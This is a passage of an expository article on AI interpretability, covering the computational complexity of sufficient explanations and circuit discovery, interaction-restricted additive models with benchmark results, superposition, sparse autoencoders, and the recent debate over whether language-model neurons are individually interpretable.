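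ProxySPEX wouldn't take less compute for an input of a million tokens. Butler and colleagues set its number of runs to between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Even at the low end, a million tokens would require about 40 million runs.

The practical alternative is to use larger input features, as Kang and colleagues did when they masked whole sentences in HotpotQA. Dividing a million tokens into 1,000 passages brings the number of features within SPEX's range. Methods that look inside the network are also starting to use larger units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes token-by-token explanations of long conversations as cumbersome to inspect, and averages the model's internal activations over each turn before extracting learned features (properties of the input that the network represents).

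Larger units hide what happens inside them. "Never" and "fails" would be in the same passage, and the explanation could only score that passage as a whole. Kang and colleagues cite several methods that search in two stages, first for the passages that matter and then for the words within them. But those methods score each passage separately, so they could discard two passages that affect the answer only in combination.

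## How much computation does a provably correct explanation need?

SPEX fits its explanation to one sample of the model's outputs and tests it on another, so it offers no guarantee about inputs outside those samples. Some other explanations come with a proof. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For example, debt at 40% of income and three late payments are a sufficient explanation of a refusal if the bank's model would refuse every applicant with those two values. A sufficient explanation is the same as an anchor with 100% precision.

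An explanation that includes every input is always sufficient, so the useful task is to find the smallest sufficient one. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs, testing every set of inputs against every way of filling in the rest takes $3^n$ runs of the model. For 30 inputs, that is about $2 \times 10^{14}$ runs. Whether a faster method exists depends on the kind of model.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case.

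- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the size, such as $n^2$.
- NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Whether changing three entries could reverse a refusal is such a problem, because one altered form that the model approves proves that it could.
- coNP contains the problems where a "no" has a short proof. One approved applicant with the same debt and late payments proves that those two entries are not sufficient.
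- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems such as whether some set of three entries is sufficient. A proposed set doesn't settle this quickly, because checking the set is itself a coNP problem.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many ways of completing a half-filled form lead to approval.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Every known method for NP-complete problems takes exponential work in the worst case, and nearly all researchers believe that no method can avoid this. They expect $\Sigma_2^p$ to be harder than NP, and #P harder still.

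### Trees, linear classifiers and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues use these complexity classes to test the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions take less computation to answer. All inputs and outputs are yes or no, and the networks use ReLU neurons.

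| Question about one prediction | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is some set of at most $k$ inputs sufficient? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

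Networks are never easier than the other two, but trees and linear classifiers are each easier than the other on one task. To find the smallest explanation for a linear classifier, it is enough to rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision and keep the top $k$. In a tree, for every path to a leaf with the opposite outcome, the explanation must include at least one input that keeps this applicant off that path. Choosing the fewest inputs that block all these paths is a classic NP-complete problem. Counting is easier for trees because the counts from the leaves can be added up, while for a linear classifier, counting the combinations of weights that stay below a threshold is a version of the knapsack problem.

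The last row doesn't show a difference between linear classifiers and networks. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a linear classifier to within any chosen percentage, but that under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for networks. They also found some evidence that depth matters. If a widely held conjecture is true, reversing a prediction with few changes is a harder problem for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

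### Exact Shapley values

The counting row also implies that exact Shapley values are hard to compute. Suppose each of $n$ yes-or-no inputs is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the rest. The Shapley values for one prediction add up to the model's output minus its average output. Subtracting their sum from the output therefore gives the average, and multiplying the average by $2^n$ gives the number of inputs that the model accepts. Computing exact Shapley values is thus at least as hard as counting these inputs, which is #P-hard for networks.

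Computing Shapley values is also #P-hard for linear classifiers. Each Shapley value for the classifier's internal score takes only one multiplication, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. The difficulty comes entirely from the final step, which turns the score into a yes or no and makes the inputs interact.

Decision trees are an exception. A tree is a sum of its leaves, and a leaf's average output depends only on how many of the known values agree with its path and how many disagree. A program can therefore group the $2^n$ subsets by those two numbers instead of listing them.

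### Networks without interactions

A neural additive model is a sum of small networks, each of which takes one input feature. These networks can learn curves as irregular as any other network's, but the model has no interactions between features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) showed in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that the lack of interactions makes the smallest sufficient explanation feasible to compute.

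Suppose a model adds up the effects of five inputs, approves any score of at least 0, and gives a score of 1.05. Changing each input could lower the score by at most 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. An explanation is sufficient if changing the inputs it leaves out can't lower the score by more than 1.05 in total. The smallest sufficient explanation keeps the first two inputs, because the last three can lower the score by only 0.6, and also leaving out the 0.7 input would raise that to 1.3. The usual greedy search goes through the inputs in some fixed order and drops each one if approval is still guaranteed. If it drops the 0.9 input first, it can then drop only the 0.1 input, so it keeps three.

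The hard part is finding the minimum of each curve. Bassan and colleagues do this with a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. Each call to a verifier is an NP-hard problem, but most of the calls here check tiny networks with one input. In the worst case, the number of calls grows linearly with the size of the model's description, whereas a general network can require exponentially many.

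On a breast cancer dataset, the method's explanations contained 4 inputs on average and took 36 seconds to find, while the greedy searches kept more than 16 inputs and took over 10 minutes. On HELOC, a table of applications for home-equity credit, the method's explanations were smaller than those of the better greedy search (5.6 inputs against 9.5) but took longer to find.

### What interactions change

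Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, put the interactions back. Their models have the form

$$F(x) = b + \sum_T f_T(x_T),$$

where each component $f_T$ is a small network that reads a set $T$ of input features. The order of the model is the size of the largest set. They state that for some constant order, however many inputs the model has in total, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is already $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, as it is for a general network.

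The proof in the appendix has a gap. It starts from logical formulas in which every term has at most $d$ conditions and one term contains every variable. Such a formula has at most $d$ variables, which makes the problem easy. The theorem is still true, as a different construction shows.

A standard $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is to decide, given a list of terms that each require three conditions on yes-or-no variables $x_i$ and $y_j$, whether some choice of the $x$'s guarantees that at least one term holds for every setting of the $y$'s. To reduce it to an explanation problem, we build a model that replaces each $x_i$ with two inputs, $p_i$ for "$x_i$ is true" and $q_i$ for "$x_i$ is false". The model's score is the number of terms that hold, minus ½, minus a large penalty for every $i$ with $p_i = q_i = 0$. We then explain its prediction for an input where every $p_i$ and $q_i$ is 1 and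 at least one term holds. A sufficient explanation must fix $p_i$ or $q_i$ for every $i$, because otherwise both could be 0 and the penalty would reverse the prediction. If the explanation may contain only as many inputs as there are $x$'s, it must fix exactly one of each pair and none of the $y$'s. This amounts to choosing the $x$'s, and the explanation is sufficient exactly when that choice solves the original problem.

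No component here reads more than three inputs. Pairs are enough too, because for yes-or-no values the product $abc$ is the lowest value of

$$ab + bc + ca + w(1 - a - b - c)$$

as $w$ varies between 0 and 1. Giving each term its own extra input $w$ therefore replaces every three-way component with pairwise ones.

Interactions cause this because they make it impossible to rank the inputs. In the additive example, leaving out an input reduced the safety margin by a fixed amount. When inputs interact in pairs, the reduction depends on which others are also left out, and finding the worst combination requires a separate search.

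### Two ways to make the problem tractable

Refaeli and colleagues found two restrictions that make the number of solver calls linear again. Their example has three binary inputs, set to (1, 0, 1), and two components, $f_{12}$ and $f_{23}$, which share $x_2$. The proposed explanation fixes $x_1$ and $x_3$ and leaves $x_2$ free.

| | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 0$ (actual value) | −2 | 3 | 1 |
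| $x_2 = 1$ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 0$ in $f_{12}$ and 1 in $f_{23}$ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The score is positive for both values of $x_2$, so the explanation is sufficient. The last row can't occur because $x_2$ has only one value at a time.

One restriction is to demand more of the explanation, by requiring that the prediction survive even impossible cases like the last row. The researchers call such explanations strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient, but the reverse is false, as the example shows. The benefit is that each component now has its own worst case. If $\Delta_T$ is the most that component $T$ can push the score towards the opposite decision when the omitted inputs vary, the test is

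$$\sum_T \Delta_T \le |F(x)|.$$

In the example, $f_{12}$ is already at its lowest value, so its $\Delta$ is 0. The $\Delta$ for $f_{23}$ is 5, which exceeds the margin of 1. A verifier bounds each $\Delta_T$, and a standard optimisation program then searches for the smallest set that passes.

The other restriction is on the model. Components that share inputs can be merged into one larger component, which in this example takes all three inputs and equals 1 whatever $x_2$ is. Its $\Delta$ is 0, so the explanation passes. After merging, no two components share an input, and the method finds the true smallest sufficient explanation. However, the number of $\Delta$'s doubles with each input in a merged group, so the groups must be small.

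Having few interactions therefore doesn't guarantee small groups. A model with 20 inputs and only 19 pairwise interactions can link input 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on, and merging then puts all 20 in one group. The sparse lists of interactions that SPEX finds could also merge into large groups.

### Nine benchmarks

Refaeli and colleagues tested both restrictions on nine tabular datasets, using small component networks with three hidden layers. They trained one set of models with every pair of inputs, for strongly sufficient explanations, and another with pairs only within small groups. Inputs left out of an explanation could change by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical inputs. The size and time columns list the new method's result first, then the better result of two greedy searches. Size is the average percentage of inputs included in the explanation.

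| Data (inputs) | All pairs: accuracy | Size, % | Seconds | Small groups: accuracy | Size, % | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | 86.4% | 26 / 45 | 63 / 2,200 | 86.5% | 20 / 24 | 867 / 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing (12) | 92.3% | 34 / 36 | 61 / 1,137 | 91.6% | 24 / 29 | 243 / 582 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 98.3% | 4.0 / 2.7 | 127 / 3,082 | 98.3% | 1.6 / 1.7 | 46 / 166 |
| California Housing (8) | 88.9% | 20 / 16 | 72 / 18 | 87.8% | 15.7 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 |
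| COMPAS (13) | 67.4% | 51 / 40 | 26 / 1,806 | 68.0% | 20 / 24 | 40 / 168 |
| Diabetes (8) | 72.7% | 10.2 / 9.8 | 38 / 142 | 72.7% | 8.8 / 9.7 | 69 / 59 |
| German Credit (20) | 72.5% | 65 / 74 | 137 / 3,550 | 72.5% | 31 / 55 | 216 / 1,620 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 85.3% | 29 / 27 | 131 / 2,766 | 85.3% | 19 / 25 | 183 / 921 |
| HELOC (22) | 72.5% | 38 / 72 | 910 / 3,596 | 74.1% | 21 / 55 | 710 / 2,991 |

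With small groups, the new method gave the smallest explanations on all nine tables, as the theory guarantees, and was faster on seven. Strongly sufficient explanations were faster to find than greedy ones on eight tables but smaller on only four. For one heart patient, a greedy search returned an explanation with eight inputs. The strongly sufficient explanation had five, with a proof that no set of four is strongly sufficient.

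Adding all pairwise interactions improved accuracy only modestly, from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, and left it unchanged on Heart Disease. The abstract nevertheless describes these models as much more accurate than purely additive ones. On tables like these, a lender loses little accuracy by using a model with no interactions.

The guarantees are also weaker than the definition of a sufficient explanation suggests, because they cover only a narrow range of changes. On Diabetes, the true smallest explanation averages 0.62 inputs, so it is empty for at least 38% of patients, meaning that no change within that range, to any combination of inputs, would alter the prediction. When the researchers let the omitted inputs on Heart Disease range over all the values in the data, the average explanation grew from 29% of the inputs to 61%.

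Computation time rose quickly with interaction order. On Bike Sharing, the small-group method took 4 minutes per explanation for pairs and 15 minutes for triples. At order 4, with groups of up to six inputs, it produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of cases. Accuracy at that order was 93.0%, compared with 91.6% for pairs.

### Finding circuits

The same questions apply to circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that each carry out one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by ablating (removing or overwriting) the other parts and checking whether the behaviour remains. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own is like a sufficient explanation, but made of neurons instead of inputs.

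Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many versions of this search by difficulty for networks like the MLPs inside a transformer. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match the network on every input, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The search remains hard even when the network is shallow, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. They used the same techniques to prove that small sufficient explanations are hard to find even for networks with a single hidden layer.

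Some weaker problems are easy, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so if we remove neurons in a fixed order, at some point removing a single neuron breaks the behaviour. Binary search can find such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, though any number of them may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which test parts one at a time and remove those that make little difference, solve roughly this easier problem, and that this helps explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

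Interactions between parts can make even a thorough search of this kind stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give an example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* where the output is the XOR of three parts, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ again. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any single part gives a wrong output, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together leaves a correct circuit of one part. They prove that a one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it, and give conditions under which that holds.

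Their method also proves that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a neighbourhood of the chosen images. It gives the network and the circuit the same input and uses a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. They tested it on small image classifiers from the annual competition for verifiers, and compared it with the same search using sampled images instead of proofs. The circuits are built from neurons for MNIST digits and from whole convolutional filters for the rest.

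| Images | Parts in circuit: sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 / 19 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 13 / 16 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 29 / 30 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway views | 6 / 7 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Adding a few parts was enough to make every circuit provably correct. But the sampled search took less than a second, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Their largest circuits, from a related test on CIFAR-10, had about 66 filters, while a large language model has millions of neurons.

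### Does the worst case matter?

The hardness results all concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Training is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof that finding suitable weights is NP-complete for a network with only two hidden neurons, but notes that this doesn't make every practical case hard. Companies routinely train networks with billions of weights. However, training can stop once the weights are good enough, while a proof that an explanation is sufficient must cover every case.

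Adolfi and colleagues reply that the worst case is the right place to start because so little is known about the structure of trained networks. They add that the mixed results of circuit-finding methods suggest real networks are hard as well. Those results are weak evidence, since a method can fail for reasons unrelated to complexity. They also point out that NP-complete versions of the problem can be translated into logic problems for which good solvers exist.

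The Bike Sharing results are more direct because they come from trained models rather than constructions designed to be difficult. Within an hour per case, the method solved nearly every case with pairs and triples, but it did not solve most cases at order 4. The result covers only one method and one time limit, but the difficulty appeared with only 12 inputs.

Many uses of explanations don't need a proof. Shapley values, for example, are easy to estimate by sampling. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, about 3,000 random draws, each of a feature order and a reference record, are enough to estimate one feature's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Each draw takes two runs of the model. The hardness results still hold, because they concern exact values. An error of 0.05 is small for a feature whose true value is 0.4, but it makes the estimate useless for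 one whose true value is 0.001.

Sampling is much less reliable for sufficient explanations. If 3,000 random completions of a form all lead to refusal, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of completions lead to approval. With 30 free yes-or-no entries, about a million completions could still lead to approval. Bassan and colleagues replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which cut the time from minutes to seconds. Only 31% of the resulting explanations were sufficient on a credit dataset, and 25% on HELOC, even though these models had no interactions.

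*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking whether even one input variable can be dropped without ever changing a decision is coNP-complete for systems described by compact circuits. The paper also examines a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but over all $4^{16}$ (about 4 billion) combinations, 15 were necessary. The combinations where 11 blocks are not enough may be ones that nobody will ever submit. Because this classifier is a decision tree, a program could find the necessary blocks by comparing the tree's leaves.

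Most of those 4 billion combinations don't look like digits, so 11 blocks is the more useful answer for explaining how the classifier classifies ordinary images. The 15 blocks matter if someone can choose the input, because an applicant who can adjust several entries on a form, or an attacker probing a filter, will search for the exceptions that random samples miss.

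## Can a network's neurons be read one at a time?

An explanation built from inputs and outputs can be exact and still leave out how a network reaches its answer. For the clock-arithmetic network, it would leave out the hidden sines and cosines. Researchers can instead look inside a network by recording every neuron, switching any of them off and running the same input again. Anthropic, an AI company that does much of this work, says we know exactly what simple arithmetic each neuron does, but not why all that arithmetic produces the behaviour we see.

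Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says developers who could see inside a model might be able to systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. They could also use such a model for mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions.

Researchers could interpret many neurons in early image networks one at a time by finding what activated each neuron and labeling it accordingly, but other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

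### Polysemantic neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If an explanation of some output includes this neuron, the reader doesn't know which of the four kinds of text is meant.

Such neurons seemed to be typical of language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) scored neurons in a one-layer transformer from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year used a language model to explain neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its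 most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap.

### Two learned features in one dimension

Suppose a network must store two learned features, $a$ and $b$, each either absent (0) or present (1), in a single number, $h$. It can store $a$ and discard $b$, or it can store $h = a - b$ and try to recover both later. With a linear readout, the best estimates are $h/2$ for $a$ and $-h/2$ for $b$. With a ReLU, they are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. The table gives the recovered values of $a$ and $b$ and the total squared error.

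| Present | Store only $a$ | Share, linear readout | Share, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0), error 0 | (½, −½), error ½ | (1, 0), error 0 |
| $b$ | (0, 0), error 1 | (−½, ½), error ½ | (0, 1), error 0 |
| Both | (1, 0), error 1 | (0, 0), error 2 | (0, 0), error 2 |

When only $a$ is present, the linear readout also gives −½ for $b$, an error called interference, which the ReLU removes. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, the average error is 0.05 for storing only $a$, 0.0525 for sharing with a linear readout and 0.005 for sharing with a ReLU. Sharing therefore doesn't help a purely linear network. Even if its readouts can include a constant, both linear options have an average error of exactly 0.0475, and no other linear scheme does better.

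The ReLU fails when the features are present together, so its advantage depends on this being rare. If each feature were present more than half the time, storing only $a$ would be better.

In this example the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes all of it. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU can remove small positive interference too. *Controlling Superposition* describes this as thresholding and notes how many more directions this makes usable. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$.

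Neurons become polysemantic when features share them. For example, four neurons can store six learned features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Neuron 1 then belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three features that may be unrelated. A later neuron can still recover the feature stored in neurons 1 and 2 by computing $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, which is 1 if both are on and 0 if only one is. When only one feature is present, all six readouts are correct. But if the features stored in neurons 1 and 2 and in neurons 3 and 4 are both present, all four neurons are on and all six readouts are 1, including those for the four absent features.

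*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons. The network could hardly do this without something like superposition, which represents features as combinations of neurons. Thirty neurons form 435 pairs, which is more than the number of features.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they lose

In the four-neuron example, nobody can name a single neuron, but each pair has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such combinations. It takes a list of activations $x$ from the original network and computes

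$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W(x - c) + e\bigr), \qquad x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Each $f_i$ is the strength of one learned feature, $d_i$ is the direction that represents it, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The directions, the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$, $c$ and $e$ are all learned in training, which makes $\varepsilon$ small while penalising the $f_i$ so that only a few are active at a time. The dictionary can contain many times more directions than $x$ has components. Bricken and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from their one-layer transformer this way, and researchers later trained autoencoders on much larger models.

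In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated how much the error $\varepsilon$ harms a language model when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations at a single layer. By his estimate, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because papers reported the rise in the model's loss, its average prediction error, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute. Neel Nanda, who led the clock-arithmetic work, replied that this seemed true, but that converting loss to compute is difficult and autoencoders can be useful anyway.

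A feature learned by an autoencoder may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A general feature may also stop responding to cases that a more specific one has absorbed. For example, a feature for words starting with S may miss "snake". Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, which doesn't guarantee that those features are the units the network itself uses.

### Modern neurons multiply two signals

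The neurons in the examples above take one weighted sum and apply a ReLU. Those in most current language models compute two weighted sums of the same token's numbers, $x$, and multiply them:

$$\text{activation} = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x).$$

The first factor is called the gate. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that lets positive numbers through and nearly blocks negative ones. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector $w$ by its activation and adds the result to the token's list of numbers, called the residual stream.

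| Gate sum, $g \cdot x$ | Other sum, $u \cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

A neuron of this kind is itself an interaction between two sums. If either sum is zero, the activation is zero, so with a baseline of 0, the whole 5.28 in the first row is their joint effect. Attributing it to anything earlier in the network requires a rule for splitting it between the two sums, just as the lender's refusal had to be split between debt and late payments.

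The activation can also be strongly negative. The neuron then adds a multiple of $-w$ and may do something quite different from what it does when positive. Researchers therefore often describe the two sides separately, and Cammarata calls each side a pole. A neuron with one job on each side might have been polysemantic by an older standard, but under this description it counts as two poles with one job each.

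### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether finding circuits requires autoencoders. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. Llama 3.1 8B should score "have" higher than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and lower after "The secretary near the cars". They measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the two verbs.

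For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs and kept the top ones. They fixed all the others at their average activations and tested the reduced model on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness here means

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all averaged})},$$

which is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model. They also did the reverse test, averaging only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy the preference.

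In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, a circuit of about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. In that count of 200, the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two. Autoencoder features did no better in circuits of the same size. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

Two changes account for most of the difference from earlier work. One is building circuits from the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's outputs, which are the sums of what its neurons add to the residual stream. Circuits made from the outputs were about a hundred times larger than circuits made from the activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes learned features more likely to line up with neurons during training. Nothing comparable acts on the individual numbers in the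 MLP's output.

The researchers also switched attribution methods, from integrated gradients to RelP. With integrated gradients, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than autoencoder features. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same value on the current input. For example, it treats the attention proportions and the factor by which SiLU scales its input as constants. It then multiplies a neuron's change in activation by the slope of this linear replacement.

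The neurons' multiplication needs a special rule, because multiplying each factor by its slope would count the product twice. For the activation of 5.28, each of the two factors would get 5.28. RelP halves the slopes, so each factor gets 2.64 and the two add up to 5.28. The Shapley value makes the same even split, which is a convention in both cases. The convention does little harm here, because the researchers used the attributions only to choose the neurons and tested the chosen circuits on the original model.

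They also traced how the model answers questions that need two steps, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that a person can read those neurons. A circuit of 200 neurons could faithfully reproduce the behaviour even if every neuron also had ten unrelated functions on other texts. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task, and a model may use a few neurons for grammar but many for a legal argument.

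### Did researchers misread the classic examples?

Cammarata helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In an essay, he argues that he and others misread those examples.

According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. The other classic case is a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But superposition is useful only if a later neuron does recover the feature, like the one that computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ in the example above. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron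 uses that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judged 99% to 100% of them easily interpretable in the retrained version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for different cars. If networks used superposition to save space, the smallest should instead have mixed the most unrelated things in each neuron.

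Cammarata offers an alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

For language models, his preliminary estimate from the neurons of Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent second functions were mistakes by the analysis tool, which looked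 only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was predicting the next word, "boat".

I find the size experiment the most convincing part, because the two explanations predict different results. The 90% figure is weaker evidence, since whoever decides that two jobs are related already knows what both are, and a determined reader could find some link between most pairs of topics. Gong, Lai and colleagues support part of the argument in *Signal in the Noise*, where they found that overlaps between features are not random and carry over from one language model to another. That would be surprising if each network packed its features arbitrarily. But they describe the shared associations as not fully intelligible, so there can be a reason for an overlap even when people can't interpret it.

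Other researchers told MIT Technology Review that they were unconvinced, *Media Monitor* reports. Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Cammarata himself presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

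### Predicting a neuron from its description

It was reasonable for Potts to call the essay a hunch in October, when the evidence for language models was mainly Cammarata's own audits. Three weeks later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic tests from Goodfire, with Cammarata as a co-author. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

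The researchers first tested how many activations matter. At every step, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile on the positive side or below the 3rd on the negative side, so the researchers concentrated on these.

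Tigges and colleagues next looked at a neuron's computational role, meaning which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output. They traced these connections for many of the neuron's activations and grouped similar cases into modes. A neuron that responds to varied texts through the same connections has one mode, so this method relies less on a person's judgment of whether two topics are related. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

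Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Another model reads the description and judges whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy in telling such passages from random text |
| A model simulates the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers use these in place of the real ones | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
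| An agent writes text meant to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because a vague description isn't enough to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. Among a thousand passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag about one. Finding every passage that activates a neuron therefore requires a much more precise description than understanding roughly what the neuron does.

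Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9% figure. If a strong model's loss is already low, even a small increase in it may be equivalent to training the model with much less compute.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions the sparsity result in more detail. Tigges and colleagues measured it in a single model, and they left alone the shared expert, an MLP in each layer that processes every token. If one counts its neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same rise in loss. Ordinary models without experts need more, from 37.9% of neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, although the absolute number rises with size.

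The router may also explain some of the apparent clarity. An expert that receives only computer code can't respond to poetry, so its neurons will look specialised whatever they do. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used has not yet been checked this way, and the result may differ because its router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

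### What a neuron adds

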